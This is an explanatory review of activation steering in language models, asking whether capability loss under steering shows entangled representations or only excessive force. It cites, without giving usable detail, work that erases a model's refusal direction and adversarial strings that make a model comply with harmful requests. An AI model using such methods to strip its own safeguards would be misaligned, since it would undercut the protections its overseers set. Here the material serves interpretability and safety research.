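# What capability loss under activation steering says about entangled representations

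## How steering works and how its side effects are measured

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs, without retraining it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its next word from them. Shifting these numbers in a particular direction can make the model refuse more requests, for example, or take on a different persona. Because the model's weights don't change, an operator can turn the effect up, down or off.

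Steering also changes behaviour it isn't aimed at. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model from Meta, towards honesty cut its score on a standard knowledge exam by about 16 percentage points, though honesty has no obvious connection with knowing subjects such as chemistry. The behaviour an intervention aims to change, here honesty, is called the target behaviour, and any other measured change is a side effect. Side effects can also be improvements. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 ways of controlling a model and found that weak steering sometimes improved scores outside the target, but side effects mostly grew worse as steering grew stronger. Researchers disagree about what these side effects reveal about the inside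 of the model.

### The residual stream

The models in question are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B Chat, a small chat model from Meta, that list has 4,096 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Writing h for the vector at one token, a layer does two things:

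h ← h + attention(h and the vectors of earlier tokens)

h ← h + MLP(h)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small neural network, processes each token separately. Every layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Because layers communicate by adding to one vector, everything the model computes about a sentence has to share the same space. A common hypothesis is that each concept corresponds to a direction in that space, meaning a particular combination of the vector's entries, and that the directions for unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular. Steering relies on this hypothesis. If refusal is a direction, one can shift the vector along it.

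### Finding a direction and using it

The commonest recipe for finding a direction is the difference in means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, collected 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, ran chat models on both sets, and subtracted one average from the other:

v = (mean of h on harmful instructions) − (mean of h on harmless instructions)

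They did this at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the vector that worked best on a separate set of examples as the steering vector. The same method can be used for any behaviour that has contrasting examples. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers extract "persona vectors" for character traits in the same way, starting from only a plain-language description of the trait.

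The simplest use of such a vector is activation addition:

h' = h + αv

Here α sets the steering strength, and a negative α steers away from the behaviour. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), for example, adds a persona vector at layer 20 with coefficients from −5 to 5, and uses a second model to rate how strongly each response shows the trait, from 0 to 100. Responses were less coherent at the extreme coefficients.

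Directional ablation erases instead of adding. Let r be the steering vector rescaled to length 1. The product rᵀh is then a single number, the amount of h that lies along r, and the operation takes exactly that amount away:

h' = h − r rᵀh

A two-dimensional example shows how ablation differs from addition. Let h = (3, 4) be the activation and r = (1, 0) the direction. Ablating r gives (0, 4), while adding 5r gives (8, 4). If h were already (0, 4), ablation would change nothing, but addition would still move it by 5r. Ablation therefore has no effect on activations with no component along r, and it has no strength to tune. Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction at every layer and token so that later layers could not reintroduce it. They added it at only one layer, though at all tokens.

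A third intervention uses sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active features, each with its own direction. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The SAE had 24,576 features, of which 32 could be active at any token. To steer the model, they encoded the activation as a list of feature values z and clamped one of them, setting zᵢ to a constant c regardless of its original value. They then decoded the edited list back into an activation and added back the part of the original that the SAE had failed to rebuild.

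With that last correction, and a decoder that simply sums the feature directions, the whole procedure reduces to

h' = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of the feature. Clamping a feature to a high value is therefore activation addition under another name, with a coefficient that varies from token to token. The push is largest exactly where the feature was silent, which on ordinary text is nearly everywhere.

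### How hard is the push?

How strongly a coefficient of 5 steers a model depends on the length of v and the length of the activations it is added to. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) measured activations in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and found that their length grows steeply from the early layers to the late ones. Adding the same vector therefore changes early activations proportionally more than late ones.

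The remedy is to report a ratio. The relative dose, which Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, writes as η, is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activations at that layer:

η = length of αv / typical length of h

If the added vector has length 20 and the activations at that layer have length 100, the relative dose is 20/100 = 0.2. At a later layer, where activations have length 400, the same vector gives a dose of only 0.05. If the vector v is at right angles to the activation h, adding it at a dose of 0.2 turns the activation by about 11 degrees and hardly lengthens it. The change in direction probably matters more than the change in length, because many current models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP step.

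A similar ratio can be calculated for ablation. If an activation has length 100 and a component of 5 along r, ablating r removes only that component, a change of 0.05. Any comparison between adding a direction and ablating it has to account for this, since the two changes may differ greatly in size regardless of what the direction means.

Relative dose has a weakness of its own: it measures the push going in and is silent on what comes out. Later layers respond strongly to movement in some directions and scarcely at all to movement in others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore measured the output. They took neutral prompts that had nothing to do with the target behaviour, and compared the model's next-token probabilities without steering (p) and with it (q):

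off-target KL = average over neutral prompts of Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)]

The sum runs over every possible next token w, and it is zero if steering changes nothing. If steering shifts the model from an even split between two words to 71/29, the sum for that step is about 0.1. For small steering strengths c, the sum is approximately ½c²vᵀFv, where F (the Fisher information) measures how sensitive the output is to movement in each direction. Two vectors of equal length can therefore change the output by very different amounts, so some control experiments match vectors on off-target KL instead of length.

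Off-target KL doesn't measure output quality. It rises whether steering makes a model prefer "begin" to "start" or makes it produce nonsense. Its value also depends on which neutral prompts the experimenter chose and how many tokens the comparison covers.

### What the usual tests catch and miss

Most of the evidence about lost ability comes from a few standard tests. One is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from law to physics, with four options per question. It tests a lot of factual knowledge and some reasoning, but it hardly tests writing and can miss damage to longer chains of thought.

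GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school math word problems that take several steps to solve. One mistake usually makes the final answer wrong, so the test can detect disturbances that MMLU misses. Raj chose steering strengths that kept the loss on MMLU and two similar multiple-choice tests within 3 points, then ran GSM8K on the same steered models. Accuracy fell by 10 points on average. The evidence for individual cases is weaker because Raj used only 64 problems, making each worth 1.6 points. In 42 of the 56 cases, the confidence interval included zero change.

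TruthfulQA consists of questions that people commonly answer with a falsehood, for instance about health or conspiracy theories. In the multiple-choice version, the model has to pick the true answer over the popular one. In the open version, a judge grades free answers. *IDEEA* (2026) points out that a model that refused every question would get a perfect score for truth while being useless, which is why researchers also grade answers for informativeness. Scores are harder to interpret when the target behaviour is refusal. Arditi and colleagues found that erasing the refusal direction lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each of five families. Many of the questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, which models have learned to be cautious about, so the drop may reflect the intended change in refusal rather than a side effect.

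Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers use it in two ways. Raj measured steered models' perplexity on a fixed set of Wikipedia text and found that it rose by 6.6% on average, a sign that the models had become somewhat worse at predicting ordinary prose. Vu and Nguyen had the steered model generate text, then measured the unsteered model's perplexity on that text. This method can detect gibberish, but not reliably. One small Llama model under steering answered English prompts with refusals in various other languages, yet the perplexity of its output stayed fairly close to normal. Perplexity also depends on content. It fell below the baseline when steering suppressed refusal, but that doesn't mean the model wrote better.

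Researchers mostly use another language model to judge coherence. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) used a five-point scale, from random words or no real response (1) to a clear, well-ordered text (5). Yang and colleagues had their judge grade fluency and relevance separately, which is useful because a steered model may write fluently about the wrong thing. Across individual answers, Sprejer and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.30 between coherence and correctness, so coherence accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in whether an answer was right.

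Automatic judges also need checking. Luo and colleagues compared one with three human raters on a related task, grading open answers for factual correction. The judge agreed with the raters too poorly for the team to draw firm conclusions from its grades.

### When a lower score is not lost knowledge

To get credit for an MMLU question, a model has to find the answer, match it to a letter and write the letter where the grading program will look for it. Steering can disrupt any of these steps, so a 20-point fall in the score doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost a fifth of its knowledge.

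The last is the easiest to break. Sprejer and colleagues told their models to reason aloud and then give the answer inside a marked tag, and counted a missing tag as a wrong answer. They had a reason, since responses without a tag tended to be incoherent anyway, but the rule still folds two kinds of failure into one number. On GSM8K, Vu and Nguyen could pull the two apart, because they graded each answer twice. A strict rule demanded a set format, and a lenient one took the last number in the text. One small steered model often reached the right number and lost the mark under the strict rule. (Format was not that model's only problem: at the same steering angles it did worse on every other test as well.)

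Steering can lower a multiple-choice score by biasing the model towards one letter, even if its knowledge is intact. After O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal feature, the steered model chose C far more often than any other option on MMLU, and they found no case of it refusing a question. If steering makes a model that scores 70% answer C on half of the questions regardless of content, and the model handles the other half as before, its score falls by 22.5 points to 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 47.5%. This assumes that correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters.

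Models can favour certain answer letters even without steering. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) analyses the mistakes of 24 models on multiple-choice questions. The strongest pattern in the mistakes was overall skill. The second strongest followed the letter of the correct answer, and ranged from models that tended to answer A to models that tended to answer D. When the experimenters moved the correct options to new positions, the pattern followed the letters (correlations of 0.60 to 0.64) and barely followed the questions (−0.06 to 0.16). When a steered model favours one letter, steering may only be amplifying a preference it already had.

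Rotating the answer options in the same way would be a good check on steered models. If a steered model can still pick out the correct answer in any position and merely leans towards option C, the knowledge has survived. On Llama-3.3-70B, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* also reports that a second method scored below 25% on MMLU at high strength. Random guessing would average 25%, so something other than lost knowledge probably lowered the score, such as answers the grader could not read.

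Some capability losses under steering are real, but accuracy alone can't distinguish broken reasoning from a disturbed choice of option. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), a study of models that write multiple-choice questions, describes steered outputs that appear to show each. In one, the model moved from the correct option, "heat of fusion", to its neighbour "latent heat", which looks like a disturbed choice. In another, it chose an answer that contradicted the equation in the question, which looks like broken reasoning.

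### Three meanings of "entangled"

People who find such losses often say that the behaviour and the ability are entangled. The word covers at least three different claims.

Entanglement between two behaviours can mean three things. The first is geometric overlap, which means that the directions for the two behaviours are not at right angles. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for a right angle and 1 for identical directions. The second is shared mechanism, which means that the model needs the same components or internal variables for both. The third and weakest claim is behavioural coupling, which means that steering one behaviour changes the other in the output, whatever the cause.

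Two directions can overlap even when steering along one doesn't harm the capability that uses the other. In a toy model whose residual stream has three entries, let the politeness direction be (1, 1, 0) and the arithmetic direction be (0, 1, 1), which gives an angle of 60 degrees and a cosine of 0.5. Later layers read politeness from the first entry and the running sum from the third, and nothing reads the second. Steering politeness changes only the first two entries, so the sums stay correct however strong the steering is.

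Suppose instead that the politeness and arithmetic directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), at right angles, but a single attention head (one unit of the attention step) writes both. Destroying that head removes both abilities, while adding to the first entry still does not affect arithmetic. The two abilities share a mechanism but have no geometric overlap. If each direction has its own head, nothing is shared, but politeness could still make the model open with a long paragraph of courtesies. The answer would then hit the length limit before the number appears, and the arithmetic score would fall because of coupling alone.

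Real models show at least part of this separation. Raj steered seven behaviours one at a time, always at a relative dose of 0.2, and measured the effect on the other six. The cosine between two behaviours' steering vectors weakly predicted which way the unsteered behaviour would move (a rank correlation of 0.29) and barely predicted how far (0.04).

Steering experiments directly measure only behavioural coupling, so claims about shared mechanism, which are usually the more interesting ones, need further evidence. Yang and colleagues use "entanglement" to mean that concepts "are not behaviorally independent", which is coupling. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be deeply entangled with general capabilities and describe a lack of modularity, which is closer to a claim about shared mechanism. However, they call their observations phenomenological and do not explain the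 cause.

Whether capability loss under steering is evidence of entangled representations matters to developers who want to change a model's dispositions. Suppose a developer finds a disposition to deceive and wants to remove it. If the disposition has its own components, the developer can remove it without damaging other abilities. If it shares components with planning or with modelling what other people believe, the developer may have to choose between leaving the model deceptive and damaging those abilities. The same applies to strengthening a disposition, such as refusing dangerous requests. But if the losses come from imprecise steering methods, better methods should eliminate them, and the losses reveal little about how the model is built.

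There are three competing explanations for the capability loss. First, the model may use some of the same components for the target behaviour as for its general abilities, so even a perfectly aimed intervention on those components would hurt both. Second, the steering vector may be large enough to push activations outside the range where later layers work properly, regardless of what the vector represents. Third, the examples used to compute the vector may have differed in more than the target behaviour, so the vector also includes those other differences, and they cause the loss.

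## The case that refusal and general ability share machinery

Researchers who favour the first explanation, shared components, take capability loss at face value. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Amplifying a particular feature makes the model refuse.
2. The same amplification lowers scores on tasks that have nothing to do with refusal.
3. Nothing else about the intervention explains the lower scores.
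4. Therefore the feature and those abilities share machinery.

Most of the disagreement is about whether something other than shared machinery explains the lower scores. Even if shared machinery does explain them, a model may have several ways of producing a refusal, and a result about one feature needn't hold for the others.

The evidence that some features control refusal is fairly strong. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tested this in Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open Google model, by clamping two sets of 250 SAE features, each tied to a different kind of refusal, on 50 harmless prompts. One set made the model refuse 8 of the prompts and the other 7, while random features of matched size produced no refusals in 150 attempts. The two sets also produced differently worded refusals. When asked for help learning Spanish, the model warned under one set that learning a language could be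 dangerous, and replied under the other that a language model can't personally learn anything. General disruption of the model would be unlikely to produce two such distinct styles of refusal.

### Superposition

The main theoretical reason to expect interference between refusal and other abilities is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Phi-3 Mini's residual stream has 3,072 dimensions, so at most 3,072 directions in it can be exactly perpendicular to one another. The SAE of O'Brien and colleagues has eight features for every dimension, so many of their directions have to overlap. (The team chose the size of the SAE, so this isn't a count of the features the model really has.)

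The overlaps can be tiny. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.018 for 3,072 dimensions. Suppose a later layer reads feature j by multiplying the activation with that feature's direction dⱼ. Raising feature i from zero to a value c then changes the reading of j by

c × (dᵢ · dⱼ)

With c = 12 and an overlap of 0.018, the error is about 0.2. A model can usually tolerate errors of this size, because only a few features are active at once and its MLPs can filter out weak signals. Clamping is harder to tolerate because it adds a small error to thousands of readings at once, at every token. Features with related meanings may overlap more than random directions do, which would make their errors larger.

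Superposition explains how steering a model towards refusal could disturb its arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the two share machinery. Even if entirely separate components computed refusal and arithmetic, the two would still interfere because their representations overlap in the same activation vector. Superposition also predicts that amplifying almost any feature strongly enough will do damage, whether or not the feature is related to refusal.

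### The experiment on Phi-3 Mini

To find a refusal feature, O'Brien and colleagues asked Phi-3 Mini how to make a Molotov cocktail and collected the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then steered with each one on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a test set of safe and unsafe requests, many framed as role-play. Most features had little effect. Feature 22373 had the largest effect, raising refusals of unsafe prompts from 58% to 97%, and they used it for the main experiments, clamping it after the sixth of the model's 32 layers.

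At a clamp value of 10, MMLU accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.6% and GSM8K accuracy from 82.5% to 70.0%. At 12, they fell to 36.0% and 35.6%. TruthfulQA fell less, from 65.0% to 53.8%, while the model's refusal rate on safe prompts in Wild Guard rose from 6% to 68%.

The team found no refusals in any of the three benchmarks, so refusals don't explain the lower scores. Scores fell in all 57 MMLU subjects, and the losses weren't concentrated in subjects that might make a model cautious. Marketing lost 48 points, nearly as many as high school world history, which lost 54. College mathematics lost only 5, partly because the unsteered model scored just 35% there, and guessing gives 25%. Steering removed half of the model's margin over guessing in college mathematics and three quarters of it in marketing.

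The steered model's preference for answer C must account for some of the MMLU loss, but it can't account for the loss on GSM8K, which isn't multiple choice. One GSM8K problem describes a building with 15 floors and 8 units on each, three quarters of them occupied, and asks how many units are empty. The correct answer is 30. The steered model answered 270, more than twice the number of units in the building, which looks like broken reasoning.

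O'Brien and colleagues also ruled out damage from the SAE itself. When they passed the activations through it without clamping anything, MMLU accuracy was 66.5% and GSM8K accuracy was 85.7%, close to the original model's scores. The losses therefore came from the clamp, and they extended well beyond refusal.

### The replication on Llama

The team repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using two refusal features. Overall, refusals again went up and scores went down. The table gives some of the results, in percent, with refusal rates from Wild Guard. Clamp values aren't comparable between the two models because they have different SAEs.

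| Model and intervention | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, no steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 57.5 | 76.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no steering | 59.8 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 78.9 |
| Feature 28305 at 1.0 | 67.5 | 5.4 | 66.8 | 83.9 |
| Feature 28305 at 2.0 | 76.5 | 8.5 | 63.4 | 76.6 |
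| Feature 28305 at 2.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 59.1 | 60.7 |
| Feature 28305 at 3.0 | 82.2 | 16.2 | 53.1 | 7.1 |
| Feature 22992 at 2.5 | 76.5 | 7.9 | 62.0 | 38.9 |

The results for feature 28305 fit poorly with the shared-machinery reading. Going from no steering to a clamp of 2.0 raised refusals of unsafe prompts by 17 points and lowered the GSM8K score by about 2 points. Going from 2.5 to 3.0 raised refusals by another 2 points and lowered the GSM8K score by 54. If refusing more often interfered with the machinery for arithmetic, the score should fall roughly in step with the rise in refusals, but most of that rise came before most of the drop in score.

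A defender could reply that the shared components tolerate some steering and fail only when it is too strong. That may be true, but then the strength of the steering explains much of the failure, and steering that strong would make the components fail in the same way even if it had nothing to do with refusal.

### Is the damage specific to refusal?

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with feature 216, which makes Phi-3 Mini bring up Western philosophy where it doesn't belong. When asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, the steered model wrote about Kant and the concept of the self. Amplifying this feature could lower benchmark scores more than amplifying refusal did.

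O'Brien and colleagues draw two different conclusions from their results. The abstract of their 2024 version reported only that steering can harm overall performance, and they added the suggestion of deep entanglement in the 2025 revision. In the section on philosophy, they attribute the losses to "limitations in feature steering writ large", which fits the evidence better. If steering towards philosophy does at least as much harm, the harm from steering towards refusal is weak evidence of anything specific to refusal.

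The philosophy test is far from a perfect control, though, because feature 216 isn't cleanly separate from refusal. It came out of the same search as the refusal features, so it was active while the model was refusing to explain a Molotov cocktail. In that search, steering with it raised refusals of safe prompts from 6% to 30% but lowered refusals of unsafe ones from 58% to 34%. Perhaps the automatic judge counted some philosophical digressions as refusals.

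The dose also complicates the comparison. According to the paper's appendix, training kept every feature's direction at length 1, so clamping two inactive features to the same value adds vectors of the same length. That equalises the relative dose but not necessarily the effect on the output, so a fair comparison would also match the two features on off-target KL. The two features could also lower the same score for different reasons, since a model steered towards philosophy may change the subject and never get to the number.

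A defender of shared machinery might also accept the result and say that philosophy is entangled with general ability too. Superposition predicts something like this for every feature. But a developer who wants to strengthen refusal needs to know whether it is harder to separate from other abilities than an arbitrary feature is, and a capability loss that occurs with every feature doesn't show that.

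There were already signs that steering reduces capability whichever feature is steered. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, at strengths from −20 to 20. Steering between −5 and 5 did little harm to MMLU accuracy, but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the same range held for all 29 features. For shared machinery to explain this, features as different as gender bias and left-wing ideology would have to share about the same amount with general knowledge, which would be a coincidence. The result is easier to explain if the damage depends mainly on steering strength. Anthropic suspected that adding a feature may produce extreme or "ungrammatical" internal states.

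Inside the safe range, the side effects depended on the feature's topic. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. These look like real links between topics, and they appeared at strengths that left MMLU scores largely intact, so the loss of general ability at high strengths seems to be a different phenomenon.

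### The cost of a feature and the cost of refusal

Even if feature 22373 shares machinery with arithmetic, refusal in general may not, because other features also produce refusals. At the same clamp of 12, feature 20528 left Phi-3 Mini with 76.9% on GSM8K, more than double the score under feature 22373. But feature 20528 also produced fewer refusals, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

The Llama results allow a fairer comparison. Feature 22992 at a clamp of 2.5 and feature 28305 at 2.0 gave exactly the same refusal rate on Wild Guard's unsafe prompts, 76.53%, and nearly the same MMLU score. Yet GSM8K accuracy was 38.9% with the first, a drop of 40 points, and 76.6% with the second, a drop of 2. Refusal therefore can't explain most of the 40-point drop.

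Gentler steering could also cause little capability loss in Phi-3 Mini. O'Brien and colleagues attacked the model with strings of text optimised to make it comply with harmful requests. These attacks succeeded 54% of the time without steering and 13% of the time with features 22373 and 20528 both clamped at 4. With this clamping, MMLU accuracy fell by 3 points and GSM8K accuracy rose by 2.

Wang and Miehling (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, found more generally that several distinct directions control safety refusals about equally well, though even five directions together failed to control refusals in other contexts reliably. If many directions produce the same behaviour, the one that reduces capability least sets an upper limit on the capability loss that the behaviour itself requires. Any additional loss from the other directions mostly reflects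 those particular directions.

On some tests, that limit is close to zero. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compared several ways of making a model safer while it runs, including refusal steering. At the default strength, refusal steering and some of the alternatives raised refusals of harmless prompts by 10 to 18 points, but no intervention lowered MMLU or GSM8K scores much. Some interventions lowered scores for coding and tool use, although the size of the loss varied between runs. These methods can therefore still reduce capability, and the two most popular benchmarks may be bad at detecting the loss.

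Bhargav and Zhu (2025) report improving safety and helpfulness together in *Feature-Guided SAE Steering for Refusal-Rate Control using Contrasting Prompts*. They recorded how active each of 65,536 features in Llama-3 8B was on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and ranked the features by how large and consistent the difference was. The top feature was more active on harmful prompts, so they suppressed it. The model's safety score rose by 18.9% over the baseline and its helpfulness score by 11.1%.

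This is a limited counterexample to the idea that safety gains always bring losses elsewhere. The two gains came at different strengths, 18.9% at −2 and 11.1% at −4, so they don't describe a single steered model. Helpfulness here was a win rate, how often an automatic judge preferred the model's answers to those of a strong reference model, and it may not track knowledge or reasoning. Bhargav and Zhu also suppressed a feature, whereas O'Brien and colleagues amplified one. But suppression can reduce helpfulness too. Suppressing a second feature improved safety by about 10% and lowered the helpfulness score by 26%, while amplifying a third improved safety by 9% and lowered helpfulness by 16%. The loss that accompanied safety gains varied widely from feature to feature, as it had in Llama 3.1.

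### Evidence from outside steering

The most thorough defence of shared machinery comes from a study of model weights rather than steering. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) examined five Llama and Qwen models. They extracted the dominant directions of the weight change that safety training had produced. Then they trained the models further, either on math problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions.

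The safety directions preserved more of both the improvement in math and the harmfulness than random directions did. If they were specific to safety, they should have mattered mainly for harmful behaviour. In another experiment, the team trained a model on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the weight change that lay along the safety directions. Harmfulness and math ability declined together.

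The team also found overlap in the models' activations. They ran 5,000 math prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and compared the dominant activation directions for each set. The directions for math and harmful prompts overlapped more than expected by chance, and sometimes more than those for the two harmful sets overlapped with each other. The team concluded that safety is "highly entangled" with the parts of the model that serve general learning.

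None of this evidence depends on a clamp value, so excessive steering can't explain it. Its weakness is that dominant directions carry most of the change or variation, and text of any kind makes a model represent things like grammar and topic. A narrow refusal signal could be separate from these and still be too small to show up among the dominant directions. Ponkshe and colleagues also describe the dominant weight directions as the ones where any change has a large effect on behaviour, and two abilities can both be sensitive to the same direction without needing the same component.

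Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, looked for overlap at a finer scale. They used published methods to identify a model's "safety region", the parameters that matter most for handling harmful requests, and repeated the search with ten different datasets. They measured agreement as the number of parameters shared by all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. For a method that works on neurons (whole rows or columns of weights), agreement in Llama-2-7B-Chat was 0.62. It dropped to 0.16 after they removed the neurons that also mattered for ordinary requests, so most of the neurons shared by all ten regions were not specific to safety.

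The method partly guarantees this result. It scores a neuron by how much the model's internal representation of a harmful request changes when the neuron is removed, so any neuron that helps the model read the request will score highly. But Li and colleagues also give a good reason to expect real sharing, because a model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful.

Probably the best argument for shared machinery is that refusal depends on understanding the request, so damage to the components that process text should harm refusal and arithmetic alike. But this doesn't show that arithmetic depends on refusal. If the model first processes the request, then classifies it as harmful, then writes a refusal signal into the residual stream, someone could amplify that signal without affecting the earlier steps. Amplifying refusal would damage arithmetic through a shared mechanism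 only if arithmetic used the refusal signal itself or something the signal controls.

In an experiment designed for another purpose, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied feature 22373's existing value instead of clamping it to a fixed one, which amplifies the feature only where the model shows some trace of it. Multiplying by 100 raised refusals of safe prompts from 22% to 33% on XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. MMLU accuracy fell by only 1 point and GSM8K accuracy by 0.1. If the model normally used this feature to solve math problems, making it a hundred times stronger should have had a visible effect. Larger factors did cause heavy losses, with MMLU accuracy down to 44% at a factor of 250. But an SAE computes some value for every feature on every token, and a large enough factor can amplify a meaningless trace until it strongly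 affects the model. The most likely explanation is that feature 22373 is almost inactive while the model does arithmetic, and that clamping it to 12 added a signal where the model normally has none.

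## The case that the push itself does the damage

Clamping a refusal feature while a model does arithmetic gives its later layers a signal they rarely receive during that task. Researchers who favour the second explanation, excessive force, think this is most of the problem. Training shaped the later layers to process the activations that earlier layers produce on ordinary text, but did not determine how they should respond to anything else. On this view, a strong enough push in almost any direction should harm the model, even if the direction is unrelated to the abilities that suffer.

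The idea depends on activations filling only a small part of the space available to them. Researchers often describe that part as a manifold, here a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A push from a point on this surface stays close to it only if the push is small. Suppose that two entries of every ordinary activation lie on a circle of radius 1, and that steering starts from (1, 0) and pushes along (0, 1). A push of 0.2 leads to (1, 0.2), which is 0.02 outside the circle. A push ten times as large leads to (1, 2), which is 1.24 outside, or about sixty times as far.

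This could explain why Anthropic found the same safe range of strengths for every feature it steered in Claude 3 Sonnet.

### A formula for the damage

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turned the idea into equations. For each prompt they used two prewritten answers, one showing the target behaviour (A₊) and one showing its opposite (A₋), and calculated how likely the model was to give each. From these probabilities they derived two scores:

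preference = log [P(A₊) / P(A₋)]

utility = log [(P(A₊) + P(A₋)) / (1 − P(A₊) − P(A₋))]

If the prompt asks for a restaurant review, preference measures whether the model leans towards praise or complaint, and utility measures whether it writes a review at all rather than gibberish or a Python script. Suppose steering changes the probability of praise from 0.3 to 0.18 and the probability of complaint from 0.1 to 0.02. Preference rises from 1.1 to 2.2 because praise is now nine times as likely as complaint, instead of three times. Utility falls from −0.4 to −1.4 because the model now writes neither 80% of the time, up from 60%.

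Xu and colleagues make two assumptions about the inside of the model. One is that the activations at a given layer lie on or near a manifold whenever the model is handling an input well. The other is that the rest of the model decodes an activation less reliably the further it lies from the manifold, and that this causes most of the damage from steering. They call the reliability "validity", a number between 0 and 1, and model it as

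D(α) = [1 + (α − α₀)² / L]^(−p)

Here α is the steering strength and α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold. L sets how far steering can go beyond that point before validity drops much, and p sets how fast it then drops. Positive and negative steering get separate values of all three. The predictions are

preference = (sα + b) · D(α) + c

utility = u · D(α) + k

where s is the effect of each unit of steering on preference, and b, c, u and k are constants. Steering affects preference in two ways, by moving the activation towards the target and by making it harder to decode. It affects utility only in the second way.

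With α₀ = 0, L = 4, p = ½ and s = 1, and ignoring the constants, steering strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give validities of 0.89, 0.71, 0.45 and 0.24 and raise preference by 0.9, 1.4, 1.8 and 1.9. Going from 4 to 8 cuts validity nearly in half and adds almost nothing to preference. One of the refusal features in Llama 3.1 behaved much like this at its highest clamp values.

To test the formulas, Xu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards psychopathic answers, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. Preference rose almost in a straight line at low strengths and then levelled off. Utility peaked near zero strength and declined on both sides. The formulas accounted for more than 95% of the variation in preference in most settings and typically more than 97% of the variation in utility.

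The curves had much the same shape when the team changed the model's weights, either directly or with LoRA (a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of extra weights), instead of adding a vector. This is good evidence that the decline comes with large changes to activations in general, not just with steering vectors.

The close fit is weaker evidence for the manifold. Xu and colleagues inferred its position from the curves rather than locating it independently, and the utility formula has up to eight adjustable numbers, enough to fit almost any smooth hump. When they repeated the exercise on test examples, they fitted the curves again, so the result shows that the shape recurs but doesn't show that the formula can predict new results. One of the new preference fits accounted for only 70% of the variation. Utility is also a narrow measure of ability. A steered model that writes an equally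 good review in different words loses utility because it has become less likely to give either of the prewritten reviews.

### The term the formula leaves out

The formula for utility also assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Xu and colleagues suppose that utility has its own direction w in activation space. Steering along v could then change utility directly, and the full formula would be

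utility = (w·h + α w·v) · D(α) + k

They dropped the term α w·v on the grounds that preference vectors typically have almost no component along w. But any overlap between a behaviour and an ability would appear in that term. A good fit without it doesn't rule out overlap either, because the separate settings for positive and negative steering could absorb much of the term's effect.

If steering has a meaningful effect that reverses with its direction, weak steering one way should raise ability and weak steering the opposite way should lower it. Yang and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google model. Some vectors slightly improved MMLU accuracy at low strengths, and reversing them erased the gains or turned them into losses. They take this as a sign of entanglement between concepts, since a generic effect of weak disturbances wouldn't depend on the direction.

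This is evidence against the view that only the size of the push matters, but it is much weaker evidence of shared machinery. Yang and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. A vector that offset a bias toward one answer letter would therefore raise the score, and its reverse would lower it, without any change in knowledge. The effect also appeared at low strengths, so it may have little to do with the steep losses at high strengths.

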